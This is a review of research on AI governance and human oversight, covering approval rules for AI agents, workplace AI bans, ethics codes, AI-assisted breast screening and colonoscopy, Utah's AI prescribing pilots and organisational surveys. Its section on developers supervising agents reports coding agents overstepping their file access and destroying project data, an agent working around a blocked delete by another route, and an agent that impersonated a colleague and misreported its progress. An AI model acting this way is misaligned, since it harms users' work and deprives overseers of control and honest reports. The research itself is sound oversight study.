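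No task required private information, so "never" would have blocked every misuse of it without hindering any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". They could not have known beforehand that the assistant would have no good reason to look. When it asked, the 23 who chose "ask" approved 15 of the requests to read bank transactions and 17 of the requests to read messages.

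Many rule-writers chose "ask", which sent the decisions back to them, but this doesn't explain why they then approved more often than the other groups did. Part of the difference in approval rates comes from selection, since the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But selection can't explain the final outcomes, because these include all 35 rule-writers. Of the 35, 19 (54%) let the agent read their messages, compared with 35% of the people asked to approve every action. Even if everyone had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked only about 54% of overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

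A rule that requires someone to refer a decision to another person is a form of human oversight, and it protects only as well as that person's judgement. If the bank's policy requires staff to refer unusual applications to a loan officer, an auditor might record the policy and the officer as two controls. For those applications they are one control, and its strength is the share of problems the officer catches.

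A weakness of firm rules in plain language is that software has to recognise what they cover. Yan also built a program in which an AI model sorts an agent's tools into categories such as deleting or spending. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have let through. These errors did not affect the experiment with users because Yan had set its categories by hand.

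Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gap between the rules group and the full-approval group was larger, at 25 points. The choices had no real consequences. Some of the overreach may also have been welcome, since 88% of the full-approval group, who reviewed every action, allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

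Overreach was also very common, at seven actions in 18. The people who had to approve every action caught about 60% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked about 6% of the necessary ones. If only one action in 50 had been excessive, people with the same rates would have blocked about five necessary actions for every excessive one.

### Rules about using AI at all

Many workplace policies tell staff when they may not use AI. The closest experiments to a test of such rules come from crowd work, where people do small online tasks for pay. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 720 workers to summarise medical abstracts. They randomly varied the wording of the instructions and whether a technical hurdle made AI harder to use, then estimated AI use with a program trained to recognise AI-written summaries.

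| Estimated AI use | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The request alone reduced AI use only slightly, while a request combined with a hurdle reduced it by more than 40%. Each group had about 80 people, so the individual figures are rough. Across all groups, though, the direct request and both hurdles had statistically significant effects. A gentler request to write "in your own words" had no clear effect.

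The request changed reported use far more than actual use. Without a hurdle, the share who said they had used ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0% after a direct request. Of 31 workers whose summaries showed clear signs of AI, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, only 11 admitted using it. A company that checks compliance with its AI policy by asking staff would probably overestimate it.

The ban also had a drawback. Among summaries the program classified as human-written, those from workers who had received the direct request contained fewer of the abstract's essential terms.

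Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a smaller test in the summer of 2025 with a survey about drones. On the platform Prolific, they found no AI use among 50 people they had asked to avoid it. In a comparison group of 50, fewer than 10%, or at most four people, had used AI, so the difference could easily be chance. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where more than 80% of respondents appeared to use AI, disabling copy-paste reduced AI use but led to poorer answers. Xu and Malkin did not try a simple request there, although there was much more AI use to reduce.

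Employees have more to lose than crowd workers if they break a rule, but they may also have a manager who wants the work finished faster. It is hard to say which would matter more at a bank.

### Codes and guidance for developers

In the best-known experiment on a written code, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios and asked what they would do. About half received the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The rest read only that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards.

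The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario. In one, a developer could copy confidential data to a personal drive to work at home. Five of the 49 professionals with the code said they would copy the data, compared with six of the 56 without it.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) summarises the experiment as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero", which overstates the result. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more in any single scenario, so it could have missed a smaller but useful effect. It also measured intentions after one reading, without training or enforcement. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect.

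Knowing about a news story may have influenced students more than the code of ethics did. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write software to cheat a test. Students who did not mention it were more willing. However, the experiment did not control which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

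*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined actual work rather than intentions. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, wrote programs to predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. Some received representative training data, and the others received data that left out some kinds of people. Within the second group, some got no help, some got a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and some got the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct the data.

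Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers putting in more effort when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and as a group they produced worse programs than engineers who received only the reminder.

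Written guidance can therefore contain the right method and still fail because people don't apply it. The software company behind the bank's loan tool would probably do better to correct the training data than to send its developers a guideline on how to do so.

Written arguments can also influence managers, sometimes for the worse. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about AI fairness. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. A policy that lists only a tool's dangers could therefore lead a bank to return to a worse process.

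### Telling someone that they are responsible

Most frameworks call for a named person to be responsible for an AI system or its decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested whether telling people they are responsible makes them check more. Their 93 participants, mostly students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two unqualified applicants and underrated a qualified one.

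A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A third group read instead that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential.

The responsibility group felt more responsible than the control group, at 3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale, but did not check significantly more. The group warned about errors did check significantly more on some measures. In the first task, they opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group and 10 in the responsibility group.

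Neither instruction led to significantly better choices. All groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so the task was probably too easy to show an improvement. People given the warning still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs.

Accountability may still help in practice, because nobody in the experiment faced real consequences and people in a laboratory may already expect the experimenter to judge them. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulator research in which responsibility did lead to more checking. They also cite evidence that people perform better when they are accountable for how they reached a decision than for its outcome. The bank could therefore ask officers to record which documents they checked, for both approvals and overrides, instead of paying them by repayment rates.

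People may also hold someone in a formal role less responsible when AI does most of the work. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a randomised experiment in which people read about a legal decision made with AI. They rated the human's responsibility at an average of 5.56 out of 7 when AI played a small part, 4.44 when it played a moderate part and 3.87 when it played a large part. The scenarios also differed in how much authority the human had, so participants may have been right to assign less responsibility. If so, a bank that wants its officers to feel responsible has to leave them some authority over decisions.

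### A stress test of the NIST framework

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested the NIST framework in consumer lending, using a language model, GPT-5.5, instead of human participants. The model played four roles at a lender: a senior executive for the whole organisation, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and a system owner. In each role, it used the framework to respond to problems with two systems, a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant, or "copilot", that helps staff assess applications.

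Simons and Broniatowski used three hard cases: a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too heavily on the system. They generated five responses for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in total. A language model then scored the responses against a fixed set of criteria.

The scoring separates three things that organisations often treat as one: governance activity, governance value and risk reduction. Governance activity means policies, committees, dashboards and documents. It has governance value when it helps the organisation notice a problem, decide what to do or correct it. Risk reduction occurs when the resulting action makes harm less likely or less severe. At the bank, a monthly report on rejections by postcode is an activity. It has value if it reaches someone who can suspend the tool, and it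 reduces risk if wrongful rejections then fall.

All 120 responses turned the framework into suitable local tasks and identified who was responsible for what. Only 57 achieved full governance value, and only 22 described a convincing way to reduce risk. Governance value depended heavily on the role.

| Simulated role | Responses with full governance value |
|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 |
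| Business-line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to the executives' authority rather than to better reasoning. System owners and middle managers could describe useful monitoring but often could not connect it to anyone able to change the system.

The type of system made little difference to governance value but a large one to risk reduction.

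| | Conventional model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Framework fully fits the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Full governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The conventional model has scores, thresholds and test results that staff can monitor and adjust. Many of the copilot's risks come from how people read its summaries and how much they rely on them, which is harder to measure or correct. For over-reliance on the copilot, seven of 20 responses achieved governance value but none achieved risk reduction.

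The test can show where a language model struggles to turn the framework into a complete plan, but not how often real lenders struggle. "Risk reduction" here means that a second model rated the plan as plausible; no loan decision changed. The test had no group without the framework, so it can't show whether the framework helped. The very small p-values only mean that GPT-5.5's answers differed consistently between prompts.

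The scoring also partly explains the result for roles. A response had governance value only if it connected the problem to someone with the authority to act, which is easier for a simulated executive who already has that authority. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that real staff would do worse, because the simulated staff knew unusually well who was responsible for what. That is plausible, but a real middle manager may also know whom to call when the official route is slow.

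The findings are more useful as hypotheses. COSO recommends that a system's owner have the authority to change it, but the simulated owners mostly lacked that authority. A better test would use human participants, keep the role the same, and give only half of the owners the power to stop the system.

### What nobody has tested

Developers can also choose from many tools meant to make their work more responsible, such as workshop guides, documentation templates and software that tests for bias. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 of these tools. Most evaluations focused on whether individual users found a tool easy to use. Only four publications directly discussed how effective the tools were, and their evidence came from settings such as a classroom and pilot workshops.

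Ease of use in a test is poor evidence that a tool will work in practice. A developer may easily complete a documentation template in a one-hour test, then find that no manager will allow time for it at work. Berman and colleagues searched for tools in late 2022 and chose a varied rather than complete sample, so they may have missed later or less visible experiments.

Several of the most widely recommended controls appear never to have been tested in an experiment. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned organisations, or departments within one, to adopt the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and then compared the harm their AI systems caused. The same goes for appointing a named system owner and for scheduled reviews of controls. Checklists for AI developers also lack such a test, although hospitals have tested surgical checklists.

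These experiments would be difficult but possible. A bank with many branches could choose half of them at random and let their managers pause the loan tool themselves, while managers at the other branches had to ask head office. It could then plant the same fault in the tool's test recommendations at every branch and measure how long each branch took to stop using the tool. The bank would have to randomise whole branches, because officers who share an office would soon learn each other's rules.

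## Human oversight in working systems

Field evidence on human oversight is harder to interpret than experimental evidence, because nobody in an ordinary workplace knows in advance which outputs are wrong. A bank can count the errors its loan officers catch but not the ones they miss. Medicine is a partial exception, because hospitals can follow patients for years and missed cancers often come to light.

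### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every examination in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify the examinations that need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or double reading without AI.

The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. A later study of the software, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, explains that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. At least one radiologist therefore still read every examination, and the score determined only whether a second one did too.

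*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews them together with the trial's earlier reports on detection and workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
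| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Counting them lets researchers estimate sensitivity, the share of cancers that the whole screening process found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

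In the Swedish programme, AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, from two readings per woman to about 1.12, so roughly 12% of examinations went to a second radiologist. The programme kept its specificity and did at least as well on interval cancers. Few other studies measure the workload of oversight this directly.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group 93. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described this as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference could be chance, because the ratio between the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers met their aim, which was to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

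In MASAI, screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, which would make their detection overdiagnosis. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

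In MASAI, the AI both sorted the examinations and marked the images, so the trial cannot show which of the two helped. It also had no group without a human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that evaluated AI alone. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many. In a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each examination, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review advises against averaging these results because the trials addressed different questions.

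A hospital that copies the Swedish rule also has to watch for software updates, which can change the scores. When researchers ran two versions of the program on past Norwegian examinations, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so either version would have sent more than half of the cancers that radiologists had missed to a single reader.

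Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors who get used to the marks may lose some of the skill they need when the software misses a growth. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation.

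Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss in a 2025 study of four Polish centres, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

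The share of these unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference makes the result more convincing. But the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall.

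The newest follow-up comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth, adenoma or not) of at least 5 millimetres.

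| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues correctly conclude that they observed no deskilling, but their data don't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

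Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation matters more for oversight, because an overseer normally works with the system every day and has to notice when it fails. The Polish doctors also worked without AI on some days, so if their decline was real, regular practice without AI was not enough to prevent it.

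### Utah's prescribing pilot

MASAI reduced human review after a randomised comparison, whereas Utah is reducing it in stages as experience accumulates. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, they check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, a technical control that limits the harm from any error the physicians miss.

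Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), exempts the company from some rules and runs for twelve months from launch. The state explicitly does not endorse the technology.

The first reduction in review has to be justified by what the physicians find, not just by the fact that 100 patients have been treated. Suppose they check 100 prescriptions, one per patient, and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate 100 prescriptions would contain none about 5% of the time. If the physicians notice only half of the serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

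| Prescriptions checked without finding a serious error | Highest plausible error rate if physicians notice every error | If they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the harm. It might be acceptable if the cream does nothing, but not if it causes a severe reaction. Physicians in experiments tend to accept some wrong advice, so Nolla would have better evidence if a second physician prescribed for some of the first 100 patients without seeing the AI's choice.

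After the 100th patient, a mistaken prescription can reach the patient before any physician sees it. Justifying this step therefore requires evidence about the speed of review as well as accuracy. A review the next morning may prevent most of the harm from an unsuitable cream, but by a month later that harm would mostly have already happened.

The last step requires a sample large enough to reveal a decline. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week, and a software update raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 5%. A week's sample would contain at least one error 64% of the time after the update, but also 18% of the time before it, so a single error is weak evidence of a decline. If the company investigated whenever physicians found three errors in four weeks, it would notice the change within the first four weeks about 77% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Patients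 would meanwhile have received a month of worse prescriptions. Returning to full approval after every significant update would be safer.

Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by drug class is sensible because success in renewing blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants.

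Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The physician and the system can both be wrong, so agreement does not establish accuracy. But if the figure does reflect accuracy, it supports less review. If 1% of renewals are wrong and physicians catch half of those, full review reduces errors only when physicians wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.5% of the correct renewals.

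Price also limits review. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, the entire fee pays for two minutes.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot is due to track safety, costs and whether patients keep taking their medicines, and TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the findings will be public. The findings will be hard to interpret unless the state compares patients in the pilot with similar patients who renew their prescriptions through a doctor.

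### How developers supervise AI agents

Software developers now oversee AI agents every day, usually by answering requests for permission to run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners in summer 2026 and then surveyed 115. Developers generally accepted limited, low-risk actions and were stricter about sensitive data, destructive commands and anything outside the task. Some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work, and some reviewed the result. They checked less when they trusted the agent or were short of time.

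Developers mostly understood an agent through what they could see, such as its logs and its changes to the code. They were less sure which data it used or what it did in the background. Salerno and colleagues also warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent blocked from deleting a file with one command might try another.

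These are people's own accounts, and developers may check less than they say. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study which found that reviewers checked code differently from how they had intended. They also cite an analysis which found that projects accepted code changes written partly by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone. Careless review could explain this, but so could the AI having worked on simpler changes.

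*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when supervision fails. It collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness.

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Weak protections in the software that runs the agent | 218 |
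| Mistakes by the AI model | 168 |
| Weak review by the user | 105 |

In 80 of the 105 cases of weak review, the user had let the agent act without asking, so no one looked at the dangerous action before the agent took it. Zhong and colleagues attribute users' decision to allow this to the number of permission prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. In one report, a user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

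In 31 cases, the permission request gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code in that file. Paying closer attention would not have helped the user much, because they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

The reports can't show how risky it is to let an agent run without prompts, because they don't cover the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 80 cases without prompts make up 28% of the reports. If 28% of all sessions also ran without prompts, the reports would give no sign that skipping prompts made damage more likely. The reports also leave out cases in which people saved their files by refusing a request, since people don't report those.

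Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users noticed the damage at once, among the cases of harm or attack where they could determine this. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report damage they never notice. About 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved losses that were at least partly permanent.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that asks users for permission less often. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a password file. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The bank's overnight hold on loan decisions works in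 the same way.

Checking only the end result may catch problems too late in some agent tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

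Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of such systems on test tasks. The first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person following along might have stopped many of these runs. However, an AI model did the labelling, and warning signs are easier to spot in a run that is known to have failed. The sample also includes no successful runs, so it can't show how often similar signs would lead an overseer to stop a run that was going well.

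### Three months of reviewing a study assistant

Developers can see what an agent does for them, but other overseers review conversations between an AI system and strangers, and may never learn whether their corrections mattered. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and the tutors had to review at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour.

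The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload bearable and had enough freedom in how they did it. They complained that the task was repetitive, that they had little contact with students or one another, and that they couldn't see what their comments achieved. They couldn't see this because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first and used them to update the assistant only once.

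For the final weeks, Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more interesting. Another change let tutors share conversations with each other, and they valued the sense of community. Neither feature removed their doubts about whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't compensate when an overseer's corrections aren't linked to the system's later behaviour.

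The study covered eight tutors at one university and had no comparison group, so it can suggest problems but not show how common they are. It also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it is unclear whether more enjoyable oversight was more accurate. A bank could still apply the lesson cheaply by telling its loan officers each month which of their overrides had led to a change in the tool. Letting officers choose their own files is riskier, because they might avoid the dull ones, where an unexpected error is easiest to miss.

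### Estimating the errors nobody saw

A change in the override rate can have opposite explanations. Suppose the bank's officers overturn 40 of every 1,000 recommendations in January and 20 in June, and all of these overrides are correct. The tool's error rate may have fallen from 8% to 4% while officers still catch half the errors. Or the error rate may still be 8% and the officers, now tired or too trusting, catch only a quarter. The override records are identical in both cases, but officers miss 20 errors per 1,000 recommendations in the first and 60 in the second.

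A second, independent review can help to tell these apart. Suppose two officers separately check the same 1,000 decisions. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, of which 12 are the same. The second officer therefore caught 12 of the first officer's 30, or 40%. If that officer catches 40% of all errors, the total is about 24 / 0.4 = 60. Together the officers found 42, so about 18 remain unseen. In general, if the two reviewers find *a* and *b* errors and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

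*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If both officers tend to overlook the same difficult cases, the estimate is too low. The method also requires a full second review of the sample, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes a file.

Following up the cases that everyone considered fine avoids this problem, which is why MASAI is so informative. The researchers waited two years to see which of the women with clear results developed cancer. The bank can follow up the loans it granted in the same way. It could also lend small amounts to a random 2% of the applicants it rejected. It would lose money on those who defaulted, but it would find out how many good applicants the tool and its overseers had been turning down.

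## Surveys and interviews on adoption

Surveys can show how many organisations say they have AI policies, named owners and human checks. The results of two large studies published in 2026 seem to conflict. In one, AI policies became much more common within a year. In the other, two thirds of organisations had no finished policy, and most of the controls measured had become rarer.

### The AI Index and McKinsey survey

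The more encouraging figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). It draws on two yearly rounds of a survey run with the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the second round ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. None of the responses came from China. Stanford HAI dates the two rounds 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey dates them 2025 and 2026, so they can look like different surveys.

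Between the rounds, the share of organisations without a responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The fall is probably too large to be chance, but the figures come from a question about what effect the policies had had. "Have not implemented" was one of the possible answers, but the question was not designed to count policies. The other 89% would include both a bank with a one-page memo about chatbots and one with detailed, tested procedures.

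In the second round, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% named the NIST framework. More named the EU's data protection regulation (60%) and the AI Act (43%). ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework were not answer options in the first round, so their figures can't show a trend. The answers also measure only influence, so a bank that borrowed two headings from the NIST framework could give the same answer as one that had worked through every item.

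The survey also asked which part of the organisation had primary responsibility for AI governance.

| Primary owner of AI governance | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% | 21% |
| Risk or compliance | 13% | 19% |
| Dedicated AI governance role | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8% |
| Legal | 7% | 6% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
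| Nobody | 9% | 5% |

Dedicated governance roles exist in 17% of organisations, up three percentage points, though Stanford HAI's summary mistakenly gives 17% as the growth. Almost every organisation now names an owner, but the survey does not establish whether that owner has the authority to switch a system off, which COSO recommends. The owner's department may also matter. A security team is well placed to stop data theft, but it might never notice that a loan tool rejects too many self-employed applicants.

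McKinsey scores each organisation's "maturity" from 1 to 4. At level 1 an organisation has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive and proactive programme. The average rose from 2.0 in the first round to 2.3 in the second, but the two averages don't measure quite the same thing because McKinsey added a category for AI agents in the second round. Asia-Pacific scored highest, at 2.5. Europe scored 2.3, despite the AI Act, and North America scored 2.2. Financial services did better than most industries. Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or controls on AI agents.

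Many organisations recognise risks that they are not working to reduce.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Infringing intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
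| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |

McKinsey singles out the gaps for intellectual property and privacy, but those for unintended actions and explainability are wider. The gap for fairness looks small mainly because so few organisations consider fairness relevant. The share working on fairness fell from 29% to 22% between the rounds. Not working on it may be reasonable for a company that uses AI to write marketing copy, but not for a bank that uses it to judge loan applicants. "Actively mitigate" could mean anything from an on-screen warning to a retrained model.

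### Rules on when a person must check

The newest survey evidence on human oversight comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's separate, general survey of AI use. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations between May and June 2026. One question was whether the organisation had determined how and when a model's outputs need a human in the loop, for instance to validate accuracy. "High performers" were more likely than others to have done so.

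High performers here are organisations that attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Only 92 respondents, about 6%, worked at one. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 92 people could be off by ten points either way. The definition is also financial, so a bank could qualify even if its loan tool was profitable because it rejected risky-looking applicants too readily.

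Tinkoff and colleagues see human-in-the-loop design as one of several practices that reinforce one another and sustain the use of AI. That is plausible, but high performers also redesign their work more often, spend more on AI and have more committed leaders, so the survey can't separate the effect of human checks from the effects of these other differences.

The item also measures whether a rule exists, not whether anyone does the checking. A respondent at a bank could answer yes because the bank's policy requires officers to review every loan above €5,000, even if the officers approve most of them unread. Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 1,078 were executives or senior managers. They probably know what rules exist but are less likely to know whether staff follow them.

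### IBM's study of breached organisations

The more discouraging figures come from an annual study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an article in a legal technology trade publication, describes the 2026 edition. That edition covers 602 organisations, across 16 countries and regions, that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers conducted 3,558 interviews.

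Of these organisations, 32% had a finished AI governance policy, down from 37% in the previous edition. Another 33% were still developing one, up from 22%, and 35% had none, down from 41%. The study also compared six controls with the year before.

| Control | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Governance framework | 39% | 33% |
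| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

Only adversarial testing, or red-teaming, became more common. In a question new to the study, 19% of organisations said their governance and security teams coordinated their work on AI.

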